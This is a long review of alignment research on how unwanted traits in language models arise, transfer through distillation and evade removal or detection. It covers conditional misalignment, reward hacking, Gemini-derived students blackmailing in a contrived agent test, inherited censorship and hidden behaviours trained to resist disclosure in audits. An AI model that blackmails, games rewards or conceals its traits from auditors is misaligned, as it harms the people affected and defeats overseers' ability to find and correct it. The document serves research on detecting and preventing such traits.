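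They also found effects on safety that MMLU doesn't measure. Training on hallucinated answers made Qwen2.5-7B comply with 72.3% of harmful requests on one benchmark, and strong preventative steering reduced this to 4.4%. Steering against sycophancy, however, raised Llama's compliance from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single run, but together they show that a steering vector can change what a model learns about refusal as well as the trait it targets.

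### Whether the trait is gone or only waiting for a cue

A model trained with an inoculation prompt may have learned to show the trait only when something like that prompt is present. It would then pass an ordinary test while keeping the trait in its weights. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found several cases of this. In one, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the malicious-assistant prompt, and the model behaved well when that prompt was removed. But misalignment returned under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which did not have this effect on the original model or one trained on secure code.

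Their most extreme example used 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, in a distinctive format, mixed with 3,000 ordinary answers. A model trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked its name in that format. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in most runs. Using the prompt again after training raised the rate to almost 100%, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back. Results varied greatly between runs, and far fewer prompts triggered the persona when training used a different inoculation prompt.

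*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) may explain why a prompt with the opposite meaning can work as a trigger. In two Qwen2.5 models, the prompts that most strongly revived a trait produced activations close to those from the inoculated training examples. This similarity predicted the trait's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational, so the activations may not cause the trait to return.

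Grant and colleagues found little support for the idea that the training prompt works only as a cue. If it did, an irrelevant prompt should protect the model as well as one that asks for the trait, but models trained with neutral prompts or random sentences kept at least 95% of the malice of unprotected models. A random vector was just as ineffective. Wichers and colleagues also found that unrelated instructions worked much less well than inoculation prompts.

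The cue still seems to contribute to the protection. Repeating one fixed prompt protected Grant and colleagues' models better than choosing from several prompts that asked for the same trait. For sycophancy, the score after training was 94.1 without protection, 41.1 with three alternating prompts and 5.6 on average with a single prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes other research that attributes part of the effect to having any fixed prompt during training. However, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that some protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. At least in those models, the weights had learned less of the trait, and the protection did not come only from tying the trait to the prompt.

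A small number of clean examples can make the unwanted trait less likely to appear when no one asks for it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied training sets in which 5% of the examples showed a wanted trait without the unwanted one. They paired these examples with varied ordinary prompts, repeated them until they made up a quarter of training, and inoculated the rest. In all six settings, the unwanted trait appeared less often under unrelated prompts than after standard inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait. The models could still show the unwanted trait when a user explicitly asked for it.

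### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

In RL, the inoculation prompt is normally present both when the model writes its answers and when it trains on them. The growth equations suggest why it could still help. Raising the share of hacks from 1% to 99% requires raising their log-odds by about 9.2. If the prompt already produces hacks 95% of the time, reaching 99% requires an increase of only about 1.7, so training has to change the weights less. The prompt may also lead the model to hacks it would otherwise have missed, so it is risky to use when hacking would have stayed rare without it.

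In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models trained with an inoculation prompt exploited a loophole in nearly every training answer, but almost never did so once the researchers removed the prompt. The permitted-hacking result from Anthropic's production environments also suggests that inoculation prompting can limit wider misalignment under RL. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that Anthropic has since used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but also cites evidence that it protects only partially against reward hacking in RL. Long training may be one reason, since Wichers and colleagues saw signs in two of their SFT settings that protection weakened with more steps.

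Training a model on its own answers may leave fewer prompts that trigger misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with SFT. They had GPT-4.1 write wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers with the same prompt. When they used the prompt again after training, about 12% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with about 22% after training on another model's wrong answers. Similar prompts no longer triggered any misalignment. Qwen3-32B did not show the benefit, so it may not extend to every model trained with RL, which also trains models on their own answers.

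Permission to hack also seems to reduce misalignment more when it is given in the prompt than when it is trained into the weights. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compared RL under prompts that allowed or requested reward hacking with RL on a model that had first learned from synthetic documents that hacking was acceptable. The prompts reduced the misalignment that followed from hacking, but the belief learned from the documents did not.

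## Observations of production models: traits that pass from one generation to the next

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose a trait and gave it to a model. Released models also have traits that nobody chose, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both traced such traits through the training of their own models.

### Traits that Gemini has before reinforcement learning

Developers usually pretrain a model, then apply SFT, then RL. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* examines which of these stages shape Gemini's behaviour. Researchers fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash using only Gemini's SFT data, then compared them with the production versions. The tests included alignment dilemmas, harmful requests, 50,000 anonymised user prompts, and a programming task in which the model could cheat instead of making its program faster.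 The SFT-only models behaved much like the production models throughout.

The researchers had not expected this result, and they caution that it may not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini. One reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested that the company's safety RL might be weak, in which case the result would provide little evidence about RL in general. Another asked how much of the behaviour came from pretraining, whose effects the experiment does not separate from those of SFT.

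*Value Drifts* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models' stances on questions of value. SFT set these stances, and later preference optimisation with widely used datasets barely changed them, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. When the researchers built preference data in which the two answers differed more in their values, preference optimisation overrode the stances set during SFT. A later training stage can therefore leave a trait unchanged simply because its data contain little that bears on the trait.

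RL may also have shaped Gemini indirectly. If an earlier model trained with RL wrote some of the SFT answers, SFT could pass on habits that RL had created. Even an SFT-only model would then show those habits.

### Swapping one teacher's answers for another's

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), Google DeepMind investigated three traits of SFT-only Gemini models:

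- Date confusion is doubt that the current year is really 2026. The researchers asked for summaries of documents dated 2026, using 800 prompts, and counted how often the model expressed such doubt.
- Negative emotion is distress when a user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong. A judge model rated its intensity from 0 to 10.
- Blackmail is a behaviour in a highly contrived test, in which an AI agent finds compromising information in a company's email and can use it as leverage.

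Deleting the training examples that show such a trait had worked surprisingly badly as a way to remove it. To find out why, the researchers developed a method they call post-training diffing. It requires two sets of training data, one that produces the trait and one that does not. They compared Gemini's training with that of Olmo 3, an open model whose SFT data are public.

The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and collected four sets of answers. One set was the original Olmo answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three. The researchers then trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set. The starting model and the prompts were the same every time, so a large difference between the resulting students had to come from the answers. A trait that appeared equally in every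 student would probably have come from Gemini's pretraining or the prompts.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the student trained on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it trained on the original Olmo answers, so the answers explain most of the difference for these two traits. The Kimi and GLM students also tended to score higher on a trait when their teachers did.

Students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail. Ability may also affect the blackmail scores, because a model has to notice that blackmail is possible before it can attempt it. Olmo almost never noticed, and the Gemini student trained on its data noticed slightly less often than the other students. But that student was also the least likely to blackmail when it did notice, so ability does not explain the whole difference.

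The experiment used Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of whichever models wrote Gemini's actual SFT data, and it took its prompts from Olmo. It therefore shows that Gemini's answers can pass these traits on to another Gemini model, but it is less direct evidence about how much of the production model's behaviour arose this way.

### Why replacing answers works better than deleting them

The researchers next looked for the prompts that mattered most. They selected the 734 prompts for which either the Gemini or the Olmo answer mentioned a date, and the 540 for which either answer involved roleplay. They then trained new students with the answers to these prompts swapped or with the prompts deleted. The pattern was the same for date confusion with the date prompts and for blackmail with the roleplay prompts:

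| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | Absent |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present |

Replacing the answers to 5% to 7% of the prompts removed the trait, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. This could happen if each of the 734 date-related answers shifted the student's behaviour by one point, towards date confusion if Gemini wrote it and away from it if it came from Olmo's data, while each of the other 9,266 answers shifted it by only 0.05 points because it gave only indirect evidence of what kind of assistant was answering.

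When all the answers come from Gemini, there are about 1,197 points in favour of date confusion. Deleting the date prompts still leaves 463 points in favour and none against. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's gives 463 points in favour and 734 against, so the trait disappears. The change is more gradual in real training. When the researchers mixed Gemini and Olmo answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, with no sudden switch at the halfway point.

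Blackmail took fewer Gemini answers to pass on than date confusion did, and was harder to trace to one kind of prompt. Almost every selection of prompts the researchers tried affected blackmail, while only the date prompts had an unusual effect on date confusion. Blackmail increased even when they used Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data. They chose these prompts from a safety dataset because one of the two answers was a refusal. The researchers think that Gemini blackmails largely because it tends to treat the test as a roleplay, and that the student inherits this tendency, which a filter that searched for blackmail would miss.

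Deleting training examples also fails to remove much more ordinary habits. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, trained an Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 SFT examples and studied seven behaviours, such as using bold text and presenting both sides of an argument. They used an AI judge, probes and gradient-based methods to rank the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour. Removing the top 10% or 25% generally reduced the behaviour no more than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% that ranked highest for it did not make the model use it less.

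Refusal was the exception, because it fell when Rosser and Lee removed the relevant examples and did not increase in a model trained only on coding problems. The other behaviours all appeared after training on coding problems alone, although some were weaker. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned them as part of a general assistant character, and that almost any chat data brings this character out. Olmo's training before SFT includes a stage with many assistant-like texts, which fits this explanation. Filtering also worked somewhat better when the researchers started from a checkpoint before that stage.

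### Subliminal learning and the exception of negative emotion

Google DeepMind's researchers considered whether subliminal learning could explain their results, since the traits persisted after related examples were deleted. They think it is unlikely, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights, and subliminal learning in number lists depends heavily on a shared base model. The students' scores also did not match their teachers', which is evidence against a mechanism that copies every trait.

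This argument rules out the theorem about shared starting weights as an explanation, but not faint cues in the meaning of the answers, which seem to have carried attitudes between model families in *Phantom Transfer*. The date and roleplay results favour such cues, because the most influential answers were recognisably connected to the trait. The researchers still could not identify the exact examples that transmitted a trait after filtering.

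The three traits did not rise and fall together, which is evidence against the idea that the student learns from the answers that it is Gemini and then imitates what its pretraining data said about Gemini. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed from Gemini's to Olmo's, but which teacher wrote the answers did not significantly affect it.

The researchers suggest two explanations for this. Gemini's SFT data may contain prompts that lead the teacher to write frustrated answers, and Olmo's may lack them. Alternatively, one of the datasets may not specify how the model should respond to repeated criticism, so the student falls back on habits from pretraining. Pretraining seems to contribute, because a pretrained Gemini model showed significantly more negative emotion than a pretrained Olmo model after both had trained on the same Olmo data.

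Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) introduced the test in *Gemma Needs Help*, which covered Google's open Gemma models as well as Gemini. They gave each model an impossible number puzzle and rejected its answers seven times. Gemma 3 27B showed strong negative emotion in more than 70% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

Soligo and colleagues then had pretrained and fully trained models continue the same partly written answers. The pretrained versions of Gemma, Qwen and Olmo behaved similarly, but later training increased distress in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. When the partial answer was neutral, for example, 6% of trained Gemma's continuations became highly frustrated, compared with 2% for its pretrained version and none for the trained Qwen and Olmo models. Gemma's distress seems to come mostly from training after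 pretraining, although the experiment doesn't show whether SFT or RL was responsible.

The researchers also found an effective way to reduce Gemma's frustration. They told the model to stay calm while it worked on puzzles, collected its calmest answers, and removed the reassuring instructions. Direct preference optimisation on 280 pairs, which favoured these answers over frustrated ones, reduced the share of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%. As in context distillation, the model learned to behave as if the prompt were there. The prompt alone was less effective. It left 10.5% of responses in three-turn conversations highly frustrated, though that figure comes from a narrower set of tests. Targeted training can therefore quickly reduce even a trait that SFT has made common.

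### The same pattern with open models

An independent researcher later tried to reproduce the Gemini results with open models. The teachers answered 20,000 prompts drawn from the same kind of Olmo data, and the students trained on the answers with LoRA. The students came from different model families than their teachers, so subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation here too.

For negative emotion, the teacher was Gemma 3 27B and the student was the pretrained version of Qwen3.5-9B. An AI judge removed every answer with even slight negative emotion, about 1,000 of the 20,000. The student still averaged 0.68 on the ten-point scale, showing more distress than a control student that had learned from a Llama model. Three passes of the judge removed nearly 2,000 answers but only lowered the average to 0.63. Both scores are low and most of the distress was mild, so the trait was much weaker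 in the student than in its teacher.

The same experiment tested whether the student was imitating what it knew about Gemma. Removing every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma, but left it just as distressed. This agrees with Google DeepMind's conclusion about Gemini. Unlike in the Gemini results, however, the choice of teacher clearly affected negative emotion. Gemma 3 27B is an unusually distressed teacher, which may have made its influence easier to detect.

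Blackmail was harder to transfer. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed in nearly every run when the test put the agent's goals in conflict with the company's. After training on Gemma's answers, the pretrained Qwen student blackmailed in at most 1% of runs. A small Llama 3.2 3B student reached only 3%, or one run in 30, and nearly half of its outputs in one set of runs were gibberish. Llama probably lacked the ability. That explanation is less convincing for Qwen, which could follow the scenario about as well as the student in which transfer succeeded.

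That student was Nemotron 3 Super, a much larger model that had already been through chat training. After training on Gemma's answers, its blackmail rate rose from 4.7% to about 26%, with a range of 21% to 31% across three training runs.

The third trait was political censorship. The test, from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026), has 90 questions on subjects that Chinese models often censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The replication measured how often a model denied the test's verified facts. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied them about 44% of the time. Because the pretrained version of that model already censored its answers, the replication used Llama 3.2 3B as the student, which denied about 1% of the facts before training.

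The table compares deleting and replacing answers for both traits, in per cent.

| Student | Blackmail | Denied facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the teacher's answers | 4.7 | about 1 |
| After training on all the answers | 25.8 | above 30 |
| After deleting answers on related subjects | 26.2 | about 35 |
| With another model's answers on related subjects | 8.7 | about 5 |

For blackmail, the related prompts were the 844 that involved roleplay, and the replacement answers came from a Qwen model that rarely blackmails. This closely matches the Gemini result. For censorship, a filter found only four answers about sensitive Chinese subjects among the 20,000, so deleting them could have little effect. The last row shows the effect of adding 660 questions about China with answers from Gemma, which is more honest about them. When Qwen answered the same 660 questions, the student denied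 48% of the facts.

Most of the censorship must therefore have come from answers about other subjects. Early follow-up work suggests that general political content may be responsible, so a broader filter might work where this one failed. The rates also overstate how common censorship is on ordinary questions, because Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that a related Qwen model had answered especially badly.

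Distillation does not always pass on this trait so strongly. Casademunt and colleagues considered testing a Llama 70B model distilled from DeepSeek R1, but left it out because it gave false answers much less often than R1. They suggest this may be because R1 was distilled into an uncensored model. The student in the replication was also an uncensored Llama model, so the starting model alone cannot explain the difference. The two cases also differed in teacher, training data and student size.

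Date confusion was difficult to reproduce. None of eight Gemma and Gemini 2.5 models doubted the date when summarising 64 documents, but neither did Gemini 3 Flash, so the test may have been too weak. A reader of Google DeepMind's post found some doubt in Gemma models, though not much more than in Qwen. The trait may be less specific to Google's models than the original comparison suggests, or it may depend on details of the prompts.

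### How a rewarded metaphor spread at OpenAI

In the Gemini studies, the teacher already had the trait, and nobody established where the teacher had acquired it. Google DeepMind's researchers nevertheless suggest that if a developer can get one model to show a behaviour, for example through RL, it should be easier to give later models the same behaviour by training them on the first model's answers. This suggestion is about cost and convenience. The researchers did not compare RL-trained teachers with other teachers, so it does not show that traits from RL transfer more strongly.

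OpenAI's investigation of goblin metaphors begins one step earlier, with the reward. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4. Investigators found it concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses did.

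The prompt alone could have explained that difference, since it asked for playfulness. But the investigators also compared answers to the same RL tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to favour answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. This doesn't prove that the words themselves raised the reward, because answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. Either way, RL would make the words more common because the answers it favoured tended to contain them, which is the hitchhiking that the Price equation describes.

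OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblin mentions grew during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if they doubled from one answer in 100 to one in 50 with the prompt, they might also have doubled from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000 without it. We would expect this pattern if training strengthened a general tendency in the weights and the prompt multiplied its effect. The absolute increase without the prompt would have been small at first and easy to miss.

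The habit could then pass into later models through reused data. OpenAI describes a loop in which RL rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain goblins, and the model starts to mention goblins more often. Developers then use some of the model's answers for SFT, which strengthens the habit further. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as other favoured creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

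OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. It also removed the reward that favoured mentions of the creatures and filtered the creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI then told its coding agent, Codex, not to mention them by adding an instruction to its prompt. The instruction suppressed the mentions but did not remove the tendency from the weights.

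The case therefore includes three of the four methods. A prompt defined the setting in which the reward applied, RL strengthened the habit, and SFT data carried examples of it to a later model. The evidence is strongest for the spread from the Nerdy setting to other settings, because OpenAI measured the habit's rate in both during training. The contribution of reused data is less certain, because GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had found the cause, and the same reward may also have acted on it directly. OpenAI's account doesn't include a comparison with a GPT-5.5 trained without the creature examples, which would be needed to separate the effects of the data and the reward.

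### Comparing natural traits with planted ones

Production models provide evidence about traits that researchers would not have thought to plant. A researcher studying blackmail would probably train a teacher on examples of blackmail, and would not discover that answers involving roleplay can pass it on. Casademunt and colleagues similarly argue that models trained to lie may be poor substitutes for models that lie for other reasons, because the planted behaviour can be unusually narrow and easy to detect.

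To check their filtering methods, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on this mix gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that an AI judge rated most responsible for the misalignment reduced this to zero, while removing 6,000 at random only reduced it to 13.9%. The same kind of judge did little better than chance on most of Olmo's natural habits. A filter that passes a test on planted traits may therefore fail on the traits a developer wants to remove.

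Production models are much less useful for isolating causes. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 differ in knowledge, style and training history as well as in how often they blackmail, and any of these differences could affect a student. A trait's origin is often unknown too. Gemini 3.1 Pro might have acquired its date confusion from pretraining, RL or the answers of an earlier model, and each would be consistent with what its students do.

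*Imprinting* avoids the first of these problems by making two opposed teachers from the same Qwen3-32B model. One learned to accept a risk of harm to people to meet its goals, and the other learned to avoid it. Both then answered the same science and mathematics questions correctly. After training on these answers, students with different base models generally moved towards their teacher's attitude. A Qwen2.5-7B student chose the safer action in 58.7% of scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and 31.0% after learning from the other. For a Granite student, the rates were 51.5% and 28.1%.

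Because the teachers were so similar, the researchers could also look for the words that transmitted the difference. The two teachers would have chosen different next words at about 2% of positions in the answers. Leaving these positions out of training reduced the gap between the Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6 points and between the Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 points. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not consistently narrow it. The gap also remained after other models had rewritten the answers, so some of the signal must lie beyond the exact wording. The effect was weaker and less consistent with a second pair of Mistral teachers.

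Both teachers in each pair acquired their attitude through fine-tuning, so the experiment does not compare methods either. To compare them, researchers could give copies of one model the same attitude through RL, SFT, a prompt or a vector, and have all the copies answer the same questions. No production model has such counterparts, and even Google has no copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro that is known to differ only in how it came to blackmail.

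## Blind audits and detection tests: which traits are easier to find?

OpenAI's investigators knew they were looking for goblins, and Google DeepMind's researchers had chosen their three traits before they began. An outside investigator usually doesn't know what to look for. In a blind audit, the investigator receives a model with an unknown trait and has to work out what it is.

### AuditBench

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues made copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, need a particular setting.

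The researchers trained each behaviour into the model in two ways. For the first, they fine-tuned it on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. A version of Claude wrote the demonstrations while following a prompt that described the behaviour, which made this a form of context distillation from one model into another. For the second, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents describing evaluators' observations of the behaviour in a fictional AI called PRISM-4. At test time, a system prompt told every model that it was PRISM-4. Each model also received one of two kinds of further training that made it less likely to disclose the behaviour when asked. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of instilling them and the two kinds of disclosure training produced 56 models.

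Every trait in AuditBench came from fine-tuning, and the benchmark compares two kinds of training data. It includes no traits induced by prompting, steering or RL.

The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and change the model's system prompt, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. The table shows average success for some of these tool sets.

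| What the agent had | Success, per cent |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5 |
| Chat and many continuations of raw text | 58.0 |
| Chat and many user messages written by the model | 53.2 |
| Chat and many answers whose opening words the tool supplied | 51.6 |
| Chat and summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9 |
| Chat and answers steered towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools test the model only through its inputs and outputs. Each uses a second language model to write up to 100 varied inputs and returns all the results together. When the agent had to write such inputs itself, these techniques worked no better than chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation, the agent never used it.

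Some tools distracted the agent and made it worse at finding traits. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. With Petri's summaries, the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But it found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60, because it relied on the summaries and asked fewer questions.

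### Separating the training method from the disclosure training

Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. The easiest group had learned its behaviours from documents and the hardest from demonstrations. The two groups had also received different disclosure training, so the gap of 29 percentage points combines the effects of both differences.

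With the disclosure training held fixed, the chat-only agent succeeded with 40.2% of the document-trained models and about 34% of the demonstration-trained ones. The gap was much larger when the agent had the tool for continuing raw text. With that tool, it found the behaviour in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models under one kind of disclosure training and 82.6% under the other. Its average across all four equally sized groups was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of only about 31% for demonstration-trained models.

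The format of the training data probably explains this. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4 has learned to write such documents, so it may describe its own behaviour when it continues text outside a conversation, while a model trained on conversations has only learned to act in a certain way. The format also explains how the agent found the favouritism towards Anthropic. When the agent had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated employees of different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for documents and 14 of 16 for demonstrations.

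Tools that read the model's activations helped mainly with document-trained models. Under one kind of disclosure training, five such tools averaged 46.9% on document-trained models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone, but made almost no difference on demonstration-trained models. Under the other kind, they did slightly worse than chat alone on both types of model. In the hardest group, no tool of any type improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

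AuditBench does not show that training on documents in itself makes a trait easier to find. The document-trained models saw many more texts than the others, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not match the groups on how strongly the models showed the behaviour.

### The comparison at equal strength

Szablewski and colleagues matched their models for strength and found no reliable ranking of training methods. They gave two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, three harmless traits: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained each trait in seven ways. Six used documents, demonstrations or direct preference optimisation (DPO), each with and without unrelated data. For the seventh, they worked the trait into OLMo's original DPO data.

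One of their main tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. They gave the oracle the differences in activations between the trained model and its predecessor on prompts unrelated to the trait. A second model, which was not told the trait, then tried to identify it from the oracle's descriptions.

Which training method was easiest to detect depended on the trait, the base model and the detection tool. The source of the training data also mattered. When the researchers generated new data for the submarine trait, the new models expressed it as often as the original ones, but it was generally harder to detect. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference.

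The version with the trait mixed into the original training data was usually among the hardest to identify. To reach the same strength of trait, the baking version of this model was trained on about 378,000 preference pairs, about 2.4% of which concerned baking, whereas the model trained only on documents needed 960 documents. Training on a large amount of varied data may leave a less obvious trace than brief training on one subject.

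The other pattern concerns spread. The researchers used the trained models as teachers for students with a different base model, and matched each student to its teacher for strength. Investigators using the oracle identified the trait in 16.3% of attempts on the students, compared with 41.1% for directly trained models. The teacher's training still mattered:

| How the teacher learned the trait | Trait identified in the student, per cent |
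|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 28.9 |
| Synthetic documents | 21.7 |
| DPO | 5.6 |

A trait can therefore become harder to find when it passes to another model, even if it stays just as strong. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training texts have an unnatural style that makes a trait easy to notice. The student learns from the teacher's ordinary answers instead, so it picks up the trait without most of that style.

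### How narrow fine-tuning leaves a readable trace

An investigator who has the model's predecessor can often find a fine-tuned trait without asking about it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 random texts and compared their activations at the middle layer. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated

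δⱼ = average over texts of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

They interpreted δ in two ways. First, they translated it into words, for example by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model name what the vector represents. Second, they added δ to the fine-tuned model's activations, which exaggerates what training changed, and had the model answer ordinary requests. A model trained on false baking facts filled its answers with recipes. A student that had picked up a preference for cats from number lists brought cats into a joke about a barista and a physicist.

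The researchers tested this on 33 models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The others were emergently misaligned, kept a secret word in a guessing game, or had learned the preference for cats. An agent based on GPT-5 received the words and the steered answers, and could send five prompts to each pair of models. It identified at least the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation differences did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent gave a largely complete description in 30% of cases and the second in 1%.

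The agent did about as well when the comparison used the original pretrained model instead of the immediate predecessor, even though the difference then also included all the changes from ordinary chat training. An investigator might therefore be able to use a public pretrained model when the developer has not released the immediate predecessor.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a constant shift towards baking lowers the loss on all of them. Nothing in the training data penalizes the shift in other contexts, so it also appears on random web pages. To test this, they reset the fine-tuned models' activations along δ to their values before fine-tuning. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning texts in all three models they tested and improved predictions of ordinary text in two of them.

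If this explanation is right, mixing ordinary text into the training data should weaken the trace, because a constant shift towards baking makes ordinary text harder to predict. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent no longer reliably identified even the general subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no such trace.

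Mixing was much less effective in Szablewski and colleagues' experiments. In eight comparisons using the oracle on OLMo models, it made the trait clearly harder to identify in two, clearly easier in two, and about equally hard in four. Differences in how strong the trait was may explain some of the disagreement. In Minder and colleagues' Llama model, the mixture that removed the trace also weakened the false belief. Szablewski and colleagues instead adjusted training until the mixed and unmixed versions were about equally strong. The two studies also used different tools and traits, so strength is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

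Some narrow training leaves almost no trace even when no chat data is mixed in. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, taught Llama 3.1 8B to choose different answers to medical questions depending on a patient's sex, age or race. Every model trained without chat data scored at least 0.989 on a scale where 1 means that none of the words recovered from δ concerned the bias. The training data included similar cases without the relevant patient feature, in which the usual answer was correct. A constant shift would have been wrong for those cases, which may be why the models didn't learn one.

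Adding chat data to this training created a different clue. The models' step-by-step reasoning began to resemble the style of the added data, with bullet lists in 11.1% of answers compared with 1.5% for the original model. An investigator could infer from this that someone had trained the model further, but could learn nothing about the medical bias. The bias was easiest to find in models that mentioned it in their reasoning. Audits also succeeded more often for race than for sex, and least often for age, so how easily a trait is found can depend on its subject as well as the training method.

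### Does reinforcement learning leave a similar trace?

None of Minder and colleagues' 33 models had learned its trait through RL. The growth equations and the forgetting experiments both suggest that RL might leave a fainter trace, because it strengthens answers the model already gives. The direct evidence so far comes from models that were trained to do tasks and had no hidden trait to find.

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked whether a trained model differs more from its starting point than from a second model trained the same way. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of Qwen3-1.7B into features. For each model, they listed the 10,000 pairs of features, one from an earlier layer and one from a later layer, that were most strongly active together. The distance between two models is the share of all listed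 pairs that appear on only one of the two lists.

| Training | Distance from the original model | Distance between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.057–0.062 | 0.034–0.038 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |
| RL, 100–300 steps | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 |

Only SFT clearly moved the model further than random variation between runs. The RL-trained models had improved at their task, but this measurement could not distinguish the effect of RL from that of a different random seed. Chen and colleagues stress that failing to detect a change does not show that there was none. The RL was light, and it updated all the weights, while SFT and DPO used LoRA. Two SFT runs that differed only in their seed were more than half as far apart as either was from the original model, so someone reading a single before-and-after comparison could also mistake random variation for a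 sign of training.

The contrast is larger in the weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after each stage of training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged after RL (in which they include DPO), compared with 6% to 15% after SFT.

Part of this contrast comes from rounding. Most of these models store weights in a format with about two or three significant digits. The next value above 1 is about 1.008, so a total change of 0.001 to a weight of 1 disappears when the model is saved. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted any change smaller than 0.00001 as no change, although that could be a substantial change to a very small weight. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged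 after RL and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Raising the learning rate in RL filled in most of the apparent gaps in the update.

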